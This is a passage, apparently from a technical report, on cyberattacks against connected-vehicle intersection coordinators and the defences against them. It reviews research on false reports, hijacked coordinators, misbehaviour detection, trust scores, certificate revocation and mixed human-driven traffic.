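Delay roughly tripled in the middle two rows of the right-hand column because the effects of the attacks accumulated. Cars waiting to turn left overflowed their lane and blocked the cars going straight. In one run, this began after less than 20 minutes. During the jam that followed, about 22% of cars took over seven minutes to make a trip that normally takes half a minute.

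The coordinator, I-SIG, followed its own rules and acted on a false report, without the attacker breaking into it. Xiang, Niu and colleagues (2021) warn in *Congestion Attack Detection in Intelligent Traffic Signal System* that congestion from such an attack could cascade through a road network. In *Detecting Data Spoofing in Connected Vehicle based Intelligent Traffic Signal Control*, Shen, Wan and colleagues used roadside sensors to detect false reports.

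These percentages do not apply directly to a signal-free intersection. A first-come, first-served coordinator would not have this flaw, because a late request cannot displace an earlier reservation. However, Chen and colleagues' attacker could cause only delay, since the lights still kept conflicting streams apart, while a false report to a coordinator that assigns speeds could also cause a crash.

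### A hijacked coordinator

A hijacked coordinator can send two cars through the same tile at the same time. In Dresner and Stone's system, this would have the same result as a coordinator restarting and losing its records, except that an attacker could repeat it with every pair of cars until somebody intervened.

An attacker who controls the coordinator could also sell quick crossings or slow down a rival company's taxis. These abuses would be harder to spot because the coordinator doesn't have to explain a rejection and traffic could still appear normal.

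In *NWADE*, Kang, Yu and colleagues rank threats to a signal-free intersection by the attacker's power. The weakest attacker controls one car, and stronger ones control several cars or the coordinator. The strongest controls both, so the coordinator can issue conflicting plans while the cars send false reports to mislead the remaining cars. The researchers note that most earlier work on vehicle network security treats the coordinator as trustworthy.

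*The Impact of Cyberattacks on Safe and Efficient Operations*, a master's thesis at Virginia Tech (McManus, 2021), simulated attacks on a city network in which cars make a reservation at each intersection. The simulations varied the number of hijacked roadside units (1, 6 or 12) and the share of attacks that succeeded (25%, 50% or 75%). The hijacked units dropped cars' requests in some runs and delayed them in others. The worst case of each kind increased delay per car by more than 20%. A single hijacked unit had very little effect on the network as a whole, though people at that intersection would still be affected. Safety also worsened as the number of hijacked units grew. The hijacked units didn't issue conflicting reservations, so the study doesn't measure the damage those could do.

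Other simulations cover traffic signals and merging lanes. *Assessment of System-Level Cyber Attack Vulnerability for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) estimates that attacks would increase average queues and delays at signalised intersections by 3% to 17%. In *Evaluating Cybersecurity Risks of Cooperative Ramp Merging in Mixed Traffic Environments* (2022), traffic performance fell by up to 55% as attacks became more common.

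Attackers could probably get into real equipment. Chen and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Ghena and colleagues, the first published security analysis of a deployed traffic-signal system, which found that the controllers had weak credentials and that an attacker could control them remotely. Insiders are a risk too. During a labour dispute in 2006, two city traffic engineers in Los Angeles broke into the signal system and disrupted the lights at four busy intersections. They pleaded guilty in 2008.

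US traffic signal cabinets usually contain a separate device that switches the lights to flashing red if it detects conflicting greens, whatever the controller's software does. This device wouldn't work at a signal-free intersection, where the coordinator sends reservations by radio and there are no lights to check. Engineers would have to build an equivalent that reads the coordinator's messages, and protect it separately from the coordinator.

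### Whether removing the coordinator limits the damage

Ahmad and colleagues argue in *Evaluations of Cyberattacks* that decentralised control is more secure, because an attacker can reach only a limited number of cars, while an attack on a central computer could compromise all of them. *Secure Control of Connected and Automated Vehicles* repeats the argument. But both papers assume that the roadside computer that keeps the list of cars is trustworthy. An attacker who took over that computer could leave a car off another's list of cars to avoid. The 2024 design also gives each car its own sensors, which would help if the cars could see each other in time. These simulations can't show that decentralisation limits the damage, because the researchers excluded the attack that matters most for the comparison.

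Chen and colleagues offer some support for the argument. They say that attacks on messages between cars can affect at most one lane at a time, while false data sent to the infrastructure can affect a whole intersection. But their comparison draws on work about platoons. When cars coordinate among themselves at an intersection, a false claim or a malicious leader can stop traffic on every road.

An attacker can target a centralised intersection through its coordinator or through any of the thousands of cars that use it. If the cars coordinate among themselves instead, the attacker has one fewer target, but each car may have more power over the others.

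As a rough illustration with invented numbers, suppose 20,000 cars cross an intersection each day and one in 10,000 is malicious. About 60 malicious cars will pass in a month, and if each can endanger ten others, 600 crossings are at risk. A coordinator that stays hijacked for the whole month endangers all 600,000. If a coordinator could fully protect cars from one another's false messages, it would put fewer crossings at risk on average than a design without one, as long as the chance of a hijack in any month was below one in a thousand. The result changes if the attacker parks a malicious car at the intersection, as in Chen and colleagues' study, because that car can do harm all day.

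The case for decentralisation is weakest when many cars share a flaw. In 2015, after two researchers took remote control of a Jeep on a public road, Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. In the Wuhan stoppage, which was apparently accidental, about 100 cars from one fleet failed on the same evening.

Estimates that treat cars as independent leave out this risk. Kang and colleagues consider 20 cars within range of one another, each with a 10% chance of being both malicious and nearby. An attacker needs 11 of them to win a majority vote. The paper raises 10% to the 11th power and gets one in 100 billion, but that is the chance for one particular set of 11 cars. The chance that any 11 or more of the 20 are malicious is about seven in ten million, still tiny.

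Suppose an attacker has found a flaw in a make of car that accounts for 40% of cars on the road. The table compares the attacker's chances of controlling enough of the 20 cars to defeat a majority vote and to defeat a Byzantine agreement protocol that tolerates six malicious cars.

| | At least 11 of 20 cars | At least 7 of 20 cars |
|---|---|---|
| Each car independently malicious, 10% chance | 0.00007% | 0.2% |
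| Shared flaw in 40% of cars | 13% | 75% |

The bottom row applies only after someone has exploited such a flaw, but it then applies at every intersection those cars visit. Most groups of 20 would contain too many malicious cars for the protocol's guarantee to hold.

Coordinators can share flaws too, so if a city buys them all from one supplier, one weakness may give an attacker access to every one. McManus's results suggest this matters because losing 12 units harmed the network far more than losing one. Giving each intersection its own coordinator limits the damage only if an attacker has to break into each one separately.

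Both designs depend on a central authority that issues keys. An attacker who controlled it could create valid certificates for any number of fake cars, or cancel those of real cars so that others ignored their messages. This would affect every intersection that trusts the authority, including those with no coordinator. Only cars that rely entirely on their sensors avoid this risk, and they can't tell a car in a hurry from one that is cheating.

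## How malicious agents are detected, and by whom

To sign a message, a car computes a short code from the message and a private key that it never sends. Anyone who receives the message can check the code with the matching public key, which the car's certificate authenticates. The check fails if somebody has altered even one digit of the message.

A false message can have a valid signature, like the midsummer warning of a slippery road described earlier. A signature also can't stop a hijacked car from driving into another one, and Kang and colleagues point out that it mainly helps to identify the culprit afterwards. Detecting a false message in time requires a second source of information about the same car. Researchers have tried roadside cameras, mathematical models of how cars move, neighbouring cars' sensors and records of past behaviour.

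### Roadside sensors

In *R2IM*, by Khayatian, Dedinsky and colleagues, the coordinator has its own cameras. It assigns each car an arrival time and speed, and the car sends back its planned acceleration, so the coordinator can calculate where the car should be at any moment.

Detection works as follows:

1. The coordinator estimates each car's position from the cameras and compares it with the expected position.
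2. If the difference exceeds a set threshold, the coordinator declares an emergency and rejects all new requests.
3. It regularly broadcasts whether there is an emergency. A car that misses the broadcast brakes as if there were one.
4. Cars that can still stop before the intersection do so. Cars that are too close to stop carry on.

The test detects mechanical failures, such as a burst tyre, as well as false reports. Because detection takes time, the gaps that protect against a single malicious vehicle must be wide enough to cover the delay. When a car passes the last point at which it could stop before the intersection, the next car must be far enough back that it could not arrive before the first had left, even at top speed. When the first car is due to leave, the next must still have room to stop in case the first has broken down inside.

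In the researchers' full-size simulation, cars are 5 metres long, travel at 20.1 metres per second and can brake at 7 metres per second squared. The last point where such a car can still stop is about 31 metres from the intersection. The car needs about 2.1 seconds to travel from there and clear an intersection 8 metres wide, so the next car must be at least 2.1 seconds behind. In the earlier reservation example, crossing cars at almost the same speed entered half a second apart. Cars whose paths do not cross must also wait for each other, because one of them might be lying about its exit.

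Khayatian and colleagues tested the design with model cars 57 centimetres long. They made the second of two cars accelerate out of control, and repeated this at intervals of a tenth of a second over a window of 1.5 seconds. The cars always stayed more than half a metre apart. In 20 hours of simulated traffic, they made 500 cars speed up or stop at random. They judged that 110 of these faults could have caused a crash, but none did.

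These results depend on good sensing. In the model tests, a motion-capture system tracked markers on each car and broadcast positions every 20 milliseconds, which is much better sensing than a roadside camera could provide in heavy rain.

The gaps also limit traffic. In simulation, R2IM outperformed a fixed-time traffic light only up to about 0.05 cars per second in each lane, or 720 an hour across four lanes. At about that level, the cars in VanMiddlesworth and colleagues' system crossed without a coordinator and with almost no delay. R2IM therefore performs best at quiet intersections, where a city is least likely to pay for cameras.

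In an earlier version of the system, described in the master's thesis *R2IM* (Dedinsky, 2019), the coordinator also uses the sensors to detect fake cars. Before accepting a request, it checks that there is a car at the location given in the request. If there isn't, it blocks the sender's network address and warns other cars to proceed with caution. An attacker could get around the block by changing the address, but each new fake car would fail the same check.

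If the car exists, the coordinator combines the reported and detected positions:

position = reported × (1 − α) + detected × α,

where α is the probability that the detection is correct. Suppose a car is 100 metres away but reports 130. With α at 0.9, the coordinator uses a position of 103 metres. At 15 metres per second, the lie then shifts the car's expected arrival by 0.2 seconds instead of 2.

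Dedinsky simulated two cars a million times for each kind of fault. Without the sensors and the wider gaps, the cars crashed in 15.9% of runs when the first car slowed down out of control, and in 3.8% when the second sped up. With them, the cars never crashed. However, the simulated sensors always detected the fault, and the counts do not include fake cars.

In the thesis, Dedinsky let a car stray up to 15 metres from its expected position just after it received a new speed, because a car cannot change speed instantly. A malicious car could use that allowance without setting off an alarm.

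### Comparing reports with predicted motion

A car can also check another car's reports itself. Keijzer and colleagues designed a detector for the attack described earlier, in which a car received false data about another car's planned acceleration and hit that car after 4.8 seconds. The detector, a sliding-mode observer, simulates both cars on the following car's computer.

1. The observer uses the reported acceleration to predict the distance between the cars and their relative speed.
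2. It compares the prediction with the car's own sensor readings.
3. It corrects the prediction towards the readings at a fixed rate, up or down.
4. From the pattern of corrections, it calculates the highest and lowest errors that honest reports could have produced. If the lowest comes out above the highest, no honest explanation is left and the observer raises an alarm.

When reports are honest, the upward and downward corrections roughly balance. A false report keeps pushing the prediction the same way, so the imbalance builds up. Suppose a car holds a steady speed but reports that it is accelerating at 2 metres per second squared. After 0.3 seconds, the model predicts a speed 0.6 metres per second too high, twice the error that Keijzer and colleagues allow for the speed sensor.

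In a simulation by Keijzer and colleagues, the attack began at 0.5 seconds and the observer detected it steadily from 0.82 seconds, about four seconds before the crash. An older method based on the same observer took until 2.73 seconds, but it can also estimate the size of the false signal, which might help the car correct for it. They therefore suggest running both methods.

They prove that the observer never raises a false alarm as long as sensor noise and uncertainty about the other car's engine stay within set limits. An attacker can exploit the same limits, because a false acceleration has exactly the same effect in the equations as uncertainty about the engine. The simulation allows that uncertainty to reach 1 metre per second squared, so the observer would not detect a lie smaller than that if its model of the engine were otherwise accurate.

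Such a lie would still do some harm. Under the paper's control formula, a constant false acceleration report of 1 metre per second squared would shrink the gap between the simulated cars from about 7.1 metres to 2.1 metres. The cars would not collide, but they would have little room for other errors.

The observer can't identify the attacker. In the simulated attack, the leading car sent accurate messages that somebody altered in transit, so any penalty for the apparent sender would have fallen on the victim. The follower also has to measure the position of a car on a crossing road, which requires side-facing sensors with a clear view or help from roadside equipment.

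An attacker might also hide inconsistencies by making some messages go missing. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data* (2026) describes incomplete data as an often overlooked problem and reports that no earlier work had treated deliberately missing data as an attack on detectors.

### Neighbours who watch each other and the coordinator

Roadside cameras do not protect against a hijacked coordinator, because the coordinator controls how their images are used. In Kang and colleagues' NWADE (Neighborhood Watch for Attack Detection and Evacuation), the cars check the coordinator's plans as well as one another's driving.

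The coordinator must publish its plans in a form that it can't quietly change later. It groups the plans of cars that arrive at about the same time into a block and signs it. Each block also contains a hash of the previous one, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents. This makes the blocks a blockchain. A car that receives a new block checks:

1. that the coordinator's signature is valid;
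2. that no two plans in the block would make cars collide;
3. that the hash matches the previous block;
4. that the new plans do not conflict with earlier ones that are still in use.

If any check fails, the car treats the coordinator as hijacked. It either leaves the intersection by the safest route it can find or pulls over, and it broadcasts a warning. A car needs to keep only the blocks for cars that may still be crossing. If crossing takes 20 seconds and the coordinator issues a block every second, the car keeps 20 blocks.

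The cars check what the plans would do, which protects them better than a signature alone. A hijacked coordinator could still sign two versions of a block and send each to a different group of cars. The cars would find out only by comparing blocks, so the scheme also relies on a good radio link between the cars.

The cars also monitor each other. Each plan includes a description of the car, such as its make and colour, so that nearby cars can recognise it.

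1. A car compares a neighbour's position and speed with the neighbour's plan.
2. If the difference is too large, it sends the coordinator a report with its sensor data.
3. The coordinator checks with its own cameras if it has them. Otherwise, it asks the cars around the suspect.
4. If most of them confirm the report, the coordinator sends every car a description of the suspect and new plans that avoid it. It also asks a different group of cars to check again, in case the first group was lying.
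5. If the report is false, the coordinator dismisses it and records who sent it.
6. If the coordinator doesn't answer, the reporting car leaves by itself and warns the others.

A car that receives such a warning checks the suspect itself if it is close enough. If not, it acts only after a certain number of cars have sent the same warning.

Kang and colleagues simulated five kinds of intersection with up to ten malicious cars. The cars detected every car that broke its plan when the coordinator was honest, and the detection rate stayed above 80% when the coordinator colluded with malicious cars. Detection took less than 360 milliseconds, the time a car at 80 km/h takes to travel 8 metres. The checks barely affected traffic flow.

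The study ran each setting only ten times. A detector that missed one attack in ten would still have about a 35% chance of a perfect score over ten runs. The study also assumed that each car could detect others up to 305 metres away, which buildings would often prevent in a city.

The simulated attackers also made false accusations. They never convinced the cars that an honest coordinator had issued conflicting plans, because every car could check the blocks for itself. Falsely accusing an honest car sometimes worked, because distant cars could not check the claim. The table shows how often this made cars leave unnecessarily.

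| Malicious cars | Honest coordinator | Hijacked coordinator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 0% | 9% |
| 10 | 5% | 14% |

If each of the ten runs counted as one success or failure, a figure such as 9% would be impossible, so these percentages are probably based on something else, such as individual cars.

Cars that share camera and lidar data face a similar problem. *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* describes ROBOSAC, in which a car combines data from a few randomly chosen neighbours and compares the result with its own sensor data. If they disagree, it tries another group. Suppose two of six neighbours are sending false data and the car picks three at a time. One in five possible groups includes neither of them, so the car needs about five attempts on average. The test is weakest for streets the car can't see, where shared data would be most useful, because the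 car has nothing to compare the reports with.

### Trust scores that change how cars drive

A detector that gives only a yes-or-no answer must either ignore a doubtful car or treat it as an attacker. In 2023, Ahmad and colleagues proposed that the coordinator instead give every car a trust score between 0 and 1 and update it many times as the car approaches. The score depends on four checks. Each check the car passes adds 0.6 to the evidence in its favor, and each one it fails adds a penalty to the evidence against it.

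| Check | Penalty |
|---|---|
| The cars that should be able to see this car report seeing it | 1,000 |
| Its first reported position is consistent | 100 |
| It moves in a physically possible way | 50 |
| It obeys the speed limits and keeps the required gaps | 1 |

At each update, the coordinator calculates

good = γ × previous good + points for passed checks

bad = γ × previous bad + penalties for failed checks

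trust = good ÷ (good + bad + h).

The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly old evidence loses weight. The constant h stops a car from earning full trust after a few good results. If a check depends on other cars, the coordinator multiplies the evidence by those cars' scores, so evidence that relies on untrusted cars counts for less. A car is trusted once its score reaches 0.9.

The table shows how this works with invented values of γ = 0.9 and h = 1, and with fully trusted witnesses.

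| Situation | Good | Bad | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car has just arrived | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It has passed every check in five updates | 9.8 | 0 | 0.91 |
| It has passed every check for a long time | 24 | 0 | 0.96 |
| It then breaks a gap rule once | 23.4 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Or it reports an impossible movement once | 23.4 | 50 | 0.31 |
| Or the cars that should see it don't report it | 23.4 | 1,000 | 0.02 |

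After the impossible movement, the car would need another 33 clean updates to get back to 0.9. Breaking a gap rule has little effect in this example, which is a weakness because Ahmad and colleagues' proof that the scheme prevents collisions requires a single breach to push a car below the threshold. To meet that requirement, engineers would have to raise the penalty or make old evidence fade faster.

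A car's trust score affects how other cars drive. Normally, a car only has to keep clear of the car just ahead of it in the crossing order, which keeps clear of the one ahead of it, and so on. An untrusted car could break this chain, so if the car just ahead has a low score, the coordinator tells the car behind it to keep clear of earlier cars too, back to the nearest one with a score of at least 0.9.

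In 2024, Ahmad and colleagues also put the score into the controller that sets each car's acceleration. The controller keeps a safety margin,

margin = distance to the other car − 1.8 × own speed − 3.78 metres,

where 1.8 seconds is a reaction time. The margin must never fall below zero, and the score limits how fast it may shrink:

rate of change of margin ≥ −c × trust × margin.

Suppose a car travelling at 15 metres per second is 60.8 metres behind another, which leaves a margin of 30 metres. With c set at 0.1, the margin may shrink by up to 3 metres per second if the other car has a score of 1, by up to 0.9 if it has a score of 0.3, and not at all if it has a score of zero. This rule is a control barrier function, which makes a car slow down gradually as it nears a limit so that the car never crosses the limit.

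The controller also allows for worst-case measurement errors. If position readings can be wrong by up to half a metre and speed readings by up to half a metre per second, it subtracts another 1.9 metres from the margin. This allowance also accounts for the small biases that an attacker can hide within normal sensor noise.

An honest car that gets a low score will lose time. Other cars keep further away from it, and under the 2023 scheme the coordinator can move it back in the crossing order, along with the cars stuck behind it. The 2024 scheme treats a car as fake if its score stays below 0.9 without rising for a set period. The coordinator then lets other cars go first, but a car directly behind the suspect may drive through the suspect's reported position only if its own sensors detect nothing there. A real car mistaken for a fake should therefore be delayed but not hit.

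That protection depends on the sensors. When Ahmad and colleagues deliberately mislabelled real cars as fake, between 95% and 99.96% of runs had no collisions between real cars, with the accuracy of the cars' vision systems ranging from 85% to 95%. They ran 100 simulations at each level of accuracy, which alone can't produce a figure as precise as 99.96%.

In simulations with 30 cars arriving at a rate of 400 an hour, the trust-based controller cut average travel time to 25 seconds, from about 30 under a fixed safety rule. During simulated attacks with fake cars, removing suspect cars from the crossing order brought travel times almost back to normal. In the 2023 tests, two to eight abnormally slow cars raised average travel time to over four minutes, and reordering the lanes cut it to at most 74 seconds.

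Attackers can target the scores themselves. By the published formula, a car with a good score could damage an honest neighbour's score by not reporting that it sees that neighbour. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception*, attacked defences that penalise cars whose sensor data conflict with the majority's. They used physical objects to make honest cars' sensors disagree, and sent no false data. The defences flagged or suppressed the targeted honest car in up to 87.76% of scenarios.

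A hijacked coordinator could also change the scores, since it keeps them. Some other controllers try to stay safe without identifying who is sending false data. In *Event-Driven Safe and Resilient Control of Automated and Human-Driven Vehicles*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated one that avoided collisions even as the false data grew exponentially.

### Why most alarms could be false

Attackers are probably rare, so even an accurate detector may flag far more honest cars than malicious ones. Suppose one car in 10,000 is malicious, and a detector catches 99% of malicious cars but also flags 1% of honest ones. Among a million cars, 100 are malicious and the detector catches 99 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 honest cars. The share of alarms that are true is

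99 ÷ (99 + 9,999) ≈ 1%.

Lowering the false-alarm rate helps much more than catching the last 1% of attackers.

| Honest cars flagged | False alarms per million cars | Alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 91% |

If two of the 20,000 cars that cross an intersection each day are attackers, a false-alarm rate of 1% produces about 200 false alarms a day. If every alarm closed the intersection for 30 seconds, as R2IM's emergency state might, false alarms would close it for about 100 minutes a day, causing delays even without an attack.

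A second check helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. If two independent detectors with these error rates must both raise an alarm, they wrongly flag one honest car in 10,000 and still catch 98% of attackers, so about half the alarms are true. NWADE applies this idea by having a second group of cars check a report. But if low sun dazzles every camera on one side of the junction, the second group will make the same mistake as the first.

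The response can also depend on how strong the evidence is. Leaving a little more room around a suspected car does almost no harm if the suspicion is wrong, which is a good argument for trust scores. Stopping all traffic requires stronger evidence, and revoking a car's right to communicate requires even stronger evidence.

If attackers exploit a flaw that many cars share, and 40% of the cars are malicious, 98.5% of the same detector's alarms are true. A sudden rush of alarms therefore deserves more weight than a single one, though it may also have an innocent cause, such as a faulty map update. The 1% false-alarm rate is invented, and the model-car tests and simulations described here did not measure how often honest cars would set off alarms on real roads. Human drivers would make false alarms more common because they rarely follow an exact plan.

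### Who issues and withdraws certificates

Detection at an intersection can protect the cars there, but the malicious car can try again at the next intersection. Stopping it permanently means withdrawing its certificates (revocation). In the United States and Europe, central authorities are responsible for this.

*A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (2018) sets out the US design, known as SCMS, which a research partnership called Crash Avoidance Metrics Partners developed with the US Department of Transportation. ISO/TC 204's *US SCMS Manager Policy*, from the international standards committee for transport systems, divides the work among several authorities:

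1. An enrolment authority confirms that a new device is entitled to certificates.
2. Through a registration authority, the device obtains short-lived pseudonym certificates, which do not name the car. It keeps switching between them so that nobody can track the car by its signature.
3. Other devices report suspicious behaviour to a misbehaviour authority.
4. If that authority decides that a device is faulty or malicious, the system adds it to a revocation list. Cars that have the list ignore the device's messages.

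The European system, CCMS, issues credentials in much the same way. According to ISO/TC 204's *EU CCMS Security Policy*, a car receives a long-term enrolment credential and uses short-lived pseudonym certificates for its routine messages. Revocation is slower, because cars do not receive a list of one another's revoked pseudonyms. The authority stops giving the malicious car new certificates and waits for the old ones to expire. A car that had already loaded a month's supply could keep signing valid messages for a month.

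Neither system is fast enough to stop an attack in progress. NWADE detected attacks in under 360 milliseconds, while a misbehaviour authority has to collect reports, decide which to believe and distribute its decision. USDOT's *Introduction to Security Credential Management System (SCMS)*, a training course on the US system, lists knowing which devices to revoke among the major challenges. If the authority revoked a car after every alarm from the detector in the example above, 99% of the cars it excluded would be honest.

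Pseudonyms make the evidence harder to collect. A car's trust score can't carry over from one intersection to the next if the car uses a new pseudonym each time, and a car with a bad score could switch pseudonyms to get rid of it. The authorities could link a car's pseudonyms, but that would weaken the privacy that pseudonyms are meant to protect.

Each system also needs a list of the root authorities whose certificates cars should accept. In the US model, according to ISO/TC 204, a group of "electors" maintains the list, and a change takes effect only when enough of them have signed it. In Europe, one body sets the rules and approves root authorities, a European Commission contact point checks their certificates, and a single Trust List Manager publishes the list. According to a presentation by van der Linden (2021), EU member states, carmakers and other organisations could each run a root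 authority, with a shared one for everybody else. An attacker would have to compromise several electors to add a false root in the US, but perhaps only the Trust List Manager in Europe.

Both systems are in use but unfinished. In the US, several companies were already issuing certificates for real deployments by 2024, according to USDOT's *Vehicle-to-Everything (V2X) Security* (2024). But the industry association 5GAA reported in *Credential Management Supporting V2X Commercial Deployments* (2025) that the US and Canada still had no common certificate policy available. A few providers had written their own policies, but 5GAA called these incomplete and said the lack of a shared policy was holding back adoption.

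Europe planned a pilot phase for 2018 to 2021. The European Commission website that publishes the trust list still has an undated notice that the site is "currently being piloted". The technical standards are also still changing. In March 2026, ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, published a new version of its certificate format (*Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Security; Security header and certificate formats; Release 2*).

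Cars that coordinate by radio without a coordinator also depend on these authorities, so removing the coordinator still leaves a central point of attack. But cars do not need to contact the authorities while crossing, so if one failed for an hour, cars could keep using the certificates they already had.

USDOT's instructors say that devices need regular internet access to stay supplied with certificates, and cars also need a connection to download new revocation lists. Mobile coverage is often poor at rural intersections, which are among the places where coordination without roadside equipment makes most sense. A car there may still accept messages from an attacker whose certificates the authority revoked days earlier.

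## What human-driven cars change

A human-driven car usually sends no plan and cannot accept a crossing time. Its driver may forget to indicate, misjudge a gap or run a red light. Most signal-free schemes assume no such cars are present. Zhong and colleagues found that, with a few exceptions, these schemes do not work with human-driven cars, but the researchers expect the move to fully automated traffic to take decades.

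A self-driving car without a compatible radio causes much the same problem. A robotaxi that crosses using only its own sensors sends no request, so a coordinator has to treat it like a human-driven car. The relevant figure is therefore the share of cars that both drive themselves and exchange messages, called "connected cars" from here on.

That share is growing slowly. US regulators proposed in 2016 to require V2V radios in new cars, but withdrew the proposal in 2023. Real deployments of cooperative systems were still uncommon in 2026.

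Even a rule requiring every new car to be connected would take years to work. If cars last 15 years, the connected share of cars on the road would reach 40% after six years and 90% after thirteen and a half. If only half of new cars were connected, the share would take 12 years to reach 40% and would never pass 50%. Sharon and Stone (2017), in *A Protocol for Mixed Autonomous and Human-Operated Vehicles at Intersections*, cite a forecast that the share will not reach 90% before 2045.

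### What each design loses

A coordinator has to keep space free for everything a human driver might do. In the earlier example with four tiles, a northbound self-driving car needed two tiles for 0.4 seconds each, or 0.8 tile-seconds. If a human driver might turn, the coordinator has to keep at least three tiles free. If it also can't predict the arrival time closely, it might have to hold each tile for 4 seconds, which makes 12 tile-seconds, or 15 times as much. The coordinator also needs physical signals, because it has no other way to tell the driver when to go.

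An auction needs a rule for cars that cannot bid. If they count as bidding nothing, they may never cross a busy road. If the city guarantees them a green light at intervals, they cross for free, and passengers in connected cars may switch off their radios to do the same. A human-driven car at the front of a lane also blocks the bidders behind it. Under the pooling rule of Carlino and colleagues, those bidders could pay to get it moving, which would benefit its driver.

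Cars that vote on a crossing order can't query a human-driven car that sends no messages, or get a commitment from it. With ten cars present, a Byzantine protocol needs seven votes, so it stalls if four or more of the cars are human-driven. The table shows how often this happens if human-driven cars arrive at random.

| Connected cars in traffic | Groups of ten that cannot reach seven votes |
|---|---|
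| 90% | 1% |
| 70% | 35% |
| 50% | 83% |

Silent cars also reduce the number of malicious cars the protocol can tolerate. With three human-driven cars among the ten, one malicious car can stop the others from deciding by withholding its vote. The connected cars could leave the human-driven ones out of the count and agree only among themselves, but the order they chose would not bind the human drivers.

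The protocol of VanMiddlesworth and colleagues has a more dangerous weakness. A car enters the intersection if it receives no conflicting claim, so unless it also checks its sensors, it will enter in front of a human driver who has the right of way.

Human-driven cars disrupt sensor-only schemes the least, because these schemes don't need messages. The schemes still have to predict when other cars will leave each conflict zone, and Soltani and colleagues' scheme assumes that every car follows the same priority rule.

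### Reservations alongside traffic lights

Dresner and Stone (2007), in *Sharing the Road*, adapted their reservation system to human drivers by keeping the traffic lights. Under their policy, FCFS-Light, the coordinator controls the lights and handles each request as follows:

1. If the car's light will be green when it arrives, the coordinator grants the request.
2. Otherwise, it simulates the crossing as before. It rejects the request if the car would need a tile that another car has reserved, or one on a path that has a green or yellow light.
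3. If the tiles are free, the car gets a reservation and may cross on red.

Human drivers obey the lights as they do now. The yellow light lasts long enough for a car that enters on yellow to clear the intersection before the coordinator releases its tiles.

Performance depends on how much of the intersection the green lights take up. In the all-lanes pattern, each road in turn gets a green light in every lane. This suits human drivers but leaves only right turns for cars with reservations. In the single-lane pattern, one lane at a time gets a green light, which leaves most of the intersection free.

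The single-lane pattern makes human drivers wait. If each green lasts 8 seconds, including the yellow, and there are three lanes on each of four roads, a full cycle takes 96 seconds. A driver who arrives at a random moment then waits about 40 seconds on average, even on an empty road. If all the lanes on a road turn green together, the cycle takes 32 seconds and the average wait is 9 seconds.

Dresner and Stone simulated an intersection with three lanes in each direction. With the all-lanes pattern, average delay fell only slightly as the share of human drivers dropped from 100% to 10%. It fell sharply once human drivers made up 5% or less and the coordinator switched to the single-lane pattern. At 5%, human drivers waited much longer than everyone else. In light traffic they also waited longer than at ordinary lights, but in heavy traffic they waited less, because ordinary lights could not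 have handled that many cars.

Dresner and Stone conclude that delays fall at every stage of adoption. Sharon and Stone report only a small gain when fewer than 90% of cars are connected. They attribute that gain to right turns on red, and say it may disappear where human drivers can also turn right on red, as they can in most of the United States.

The coordinator can change light patterns without stopping traffic. If the last car it has admitted will leave the intersection at 12:00:08, the old pattern governs crossings that end by then and the new one governs crossings that begin later. The coordinator rejects any request for a crossing that would span the change. Cars don't have to agree on when to switch, which is the hard part of changing schemes without a coordinator.

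### Sensing which lanes have human drivers

FCFS-Light keeps a path clear whenever its light is green, even if nobody is using it. Sharon and Stone's hybrid protocol adds roadside sensors and keeps the path clear only if a human driver might be there. If the coordinator detects more cars in a lane than have sent requests from that lane, it assumes that at least one of them has a human driver.

If a connected car's request is lost, the coordinator treats the car as human-driven, which causes delay but is safe. The coordinator grants reservations only up to 3.5 seconds ahead, so its sensors have time to detect approaching human drivers. At the simulated speed limit of 25 metres per second, a car covers 88 metres in that time. Human drivers must not change lanes within the sensors' range, a rule that a distracted driver could easily break.

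Sharon and Stone simulated a four-way intersection with three lanes on each road. Connected cars had shorter delays even when they made up 1% of traffic, but congestion did not improve until their share passed 10%. The table shows how many cars crossed in an hour when 600 arrived in each lane, under three rules about which way cars may go from each lane.

| Connected cars | One movement per lane | Some lanes allow a choice | One movement per lane for human drivers, any for connected cars |
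|---|---|---|---|
| None (lights only) | 4,989 | 6,242 | 4,983 |
| 1% | 5,013 | 6,239 | 4,993 |
| 10% | 5,065 | 6,309 | 5,075 |
| 50% | 5,367 | 6,514 | 5,804 |

The lane rules affected throughput more than the reservations did. Giving drivers a choice of movement in some lanes let 25% more cars through, even with no connected cars. With the more flexible lanes, making half the cars connected added only another 4%.

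The rule in the right-hand column gives connected cars the biggest advantage, and Sharon and Stone suggest using it early on to encourage people to buy them. But when 10% of cars are connected, about 20% fewer cars get through under this rule than under the flexible one. Human drivers, who would still be 90% of all drivers, would lose time so that connected cars could get through faster.

*Miniature Testbed for Validating Multi-Agent Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a test of a similar idea with miniature cars. A roadside system managed four connected cars and one human-driven car. It identified the human-driven car, let it cross, and then resumed giving the connected cars their turns. The cars moved at no more than half a metre per second, so the experiment tested the procedure but not the timing.

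Other designs leave the lights in full control. In *Safe and Efficient Coexistence of Autonomous Vehicles with Human-Driven Traffic*, Tzortzoglou, Beaver and Malikopoulos (2025) adjust the signal timing and the connected cars' speeds together to get more cars through and reduce the connected cars' energy use.

### A fourth light

Engineers at North Carolina State University propose adding a white light to traffic signals. It would come on when enough connected cars were approaching to coordinate the crossing among themselves. The university explains in *Researchers Propose a Fourth Light on Traffic Signals* that the light would also let human drivers know what is going on. They would follow the car in front, stopping when it stops and going when it goes. When too few connected cars were approaching, the signal would return to red and green.

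*White Phase Intersection Control through Distributed Coordination* (Niroumand, Hajibabai and Hajbabaie, 2022) describes a version in which the connected cars share the computing. According to NC State, delays in simulation fell by 3% when 10% of cars were connected and by 10.7% when 30% were. A version published in 2024 also allows for pedestrians. The team has tried the idea with model cars small enough to hold, according to Fortune (2024), and has suggested ports for a first pilot.

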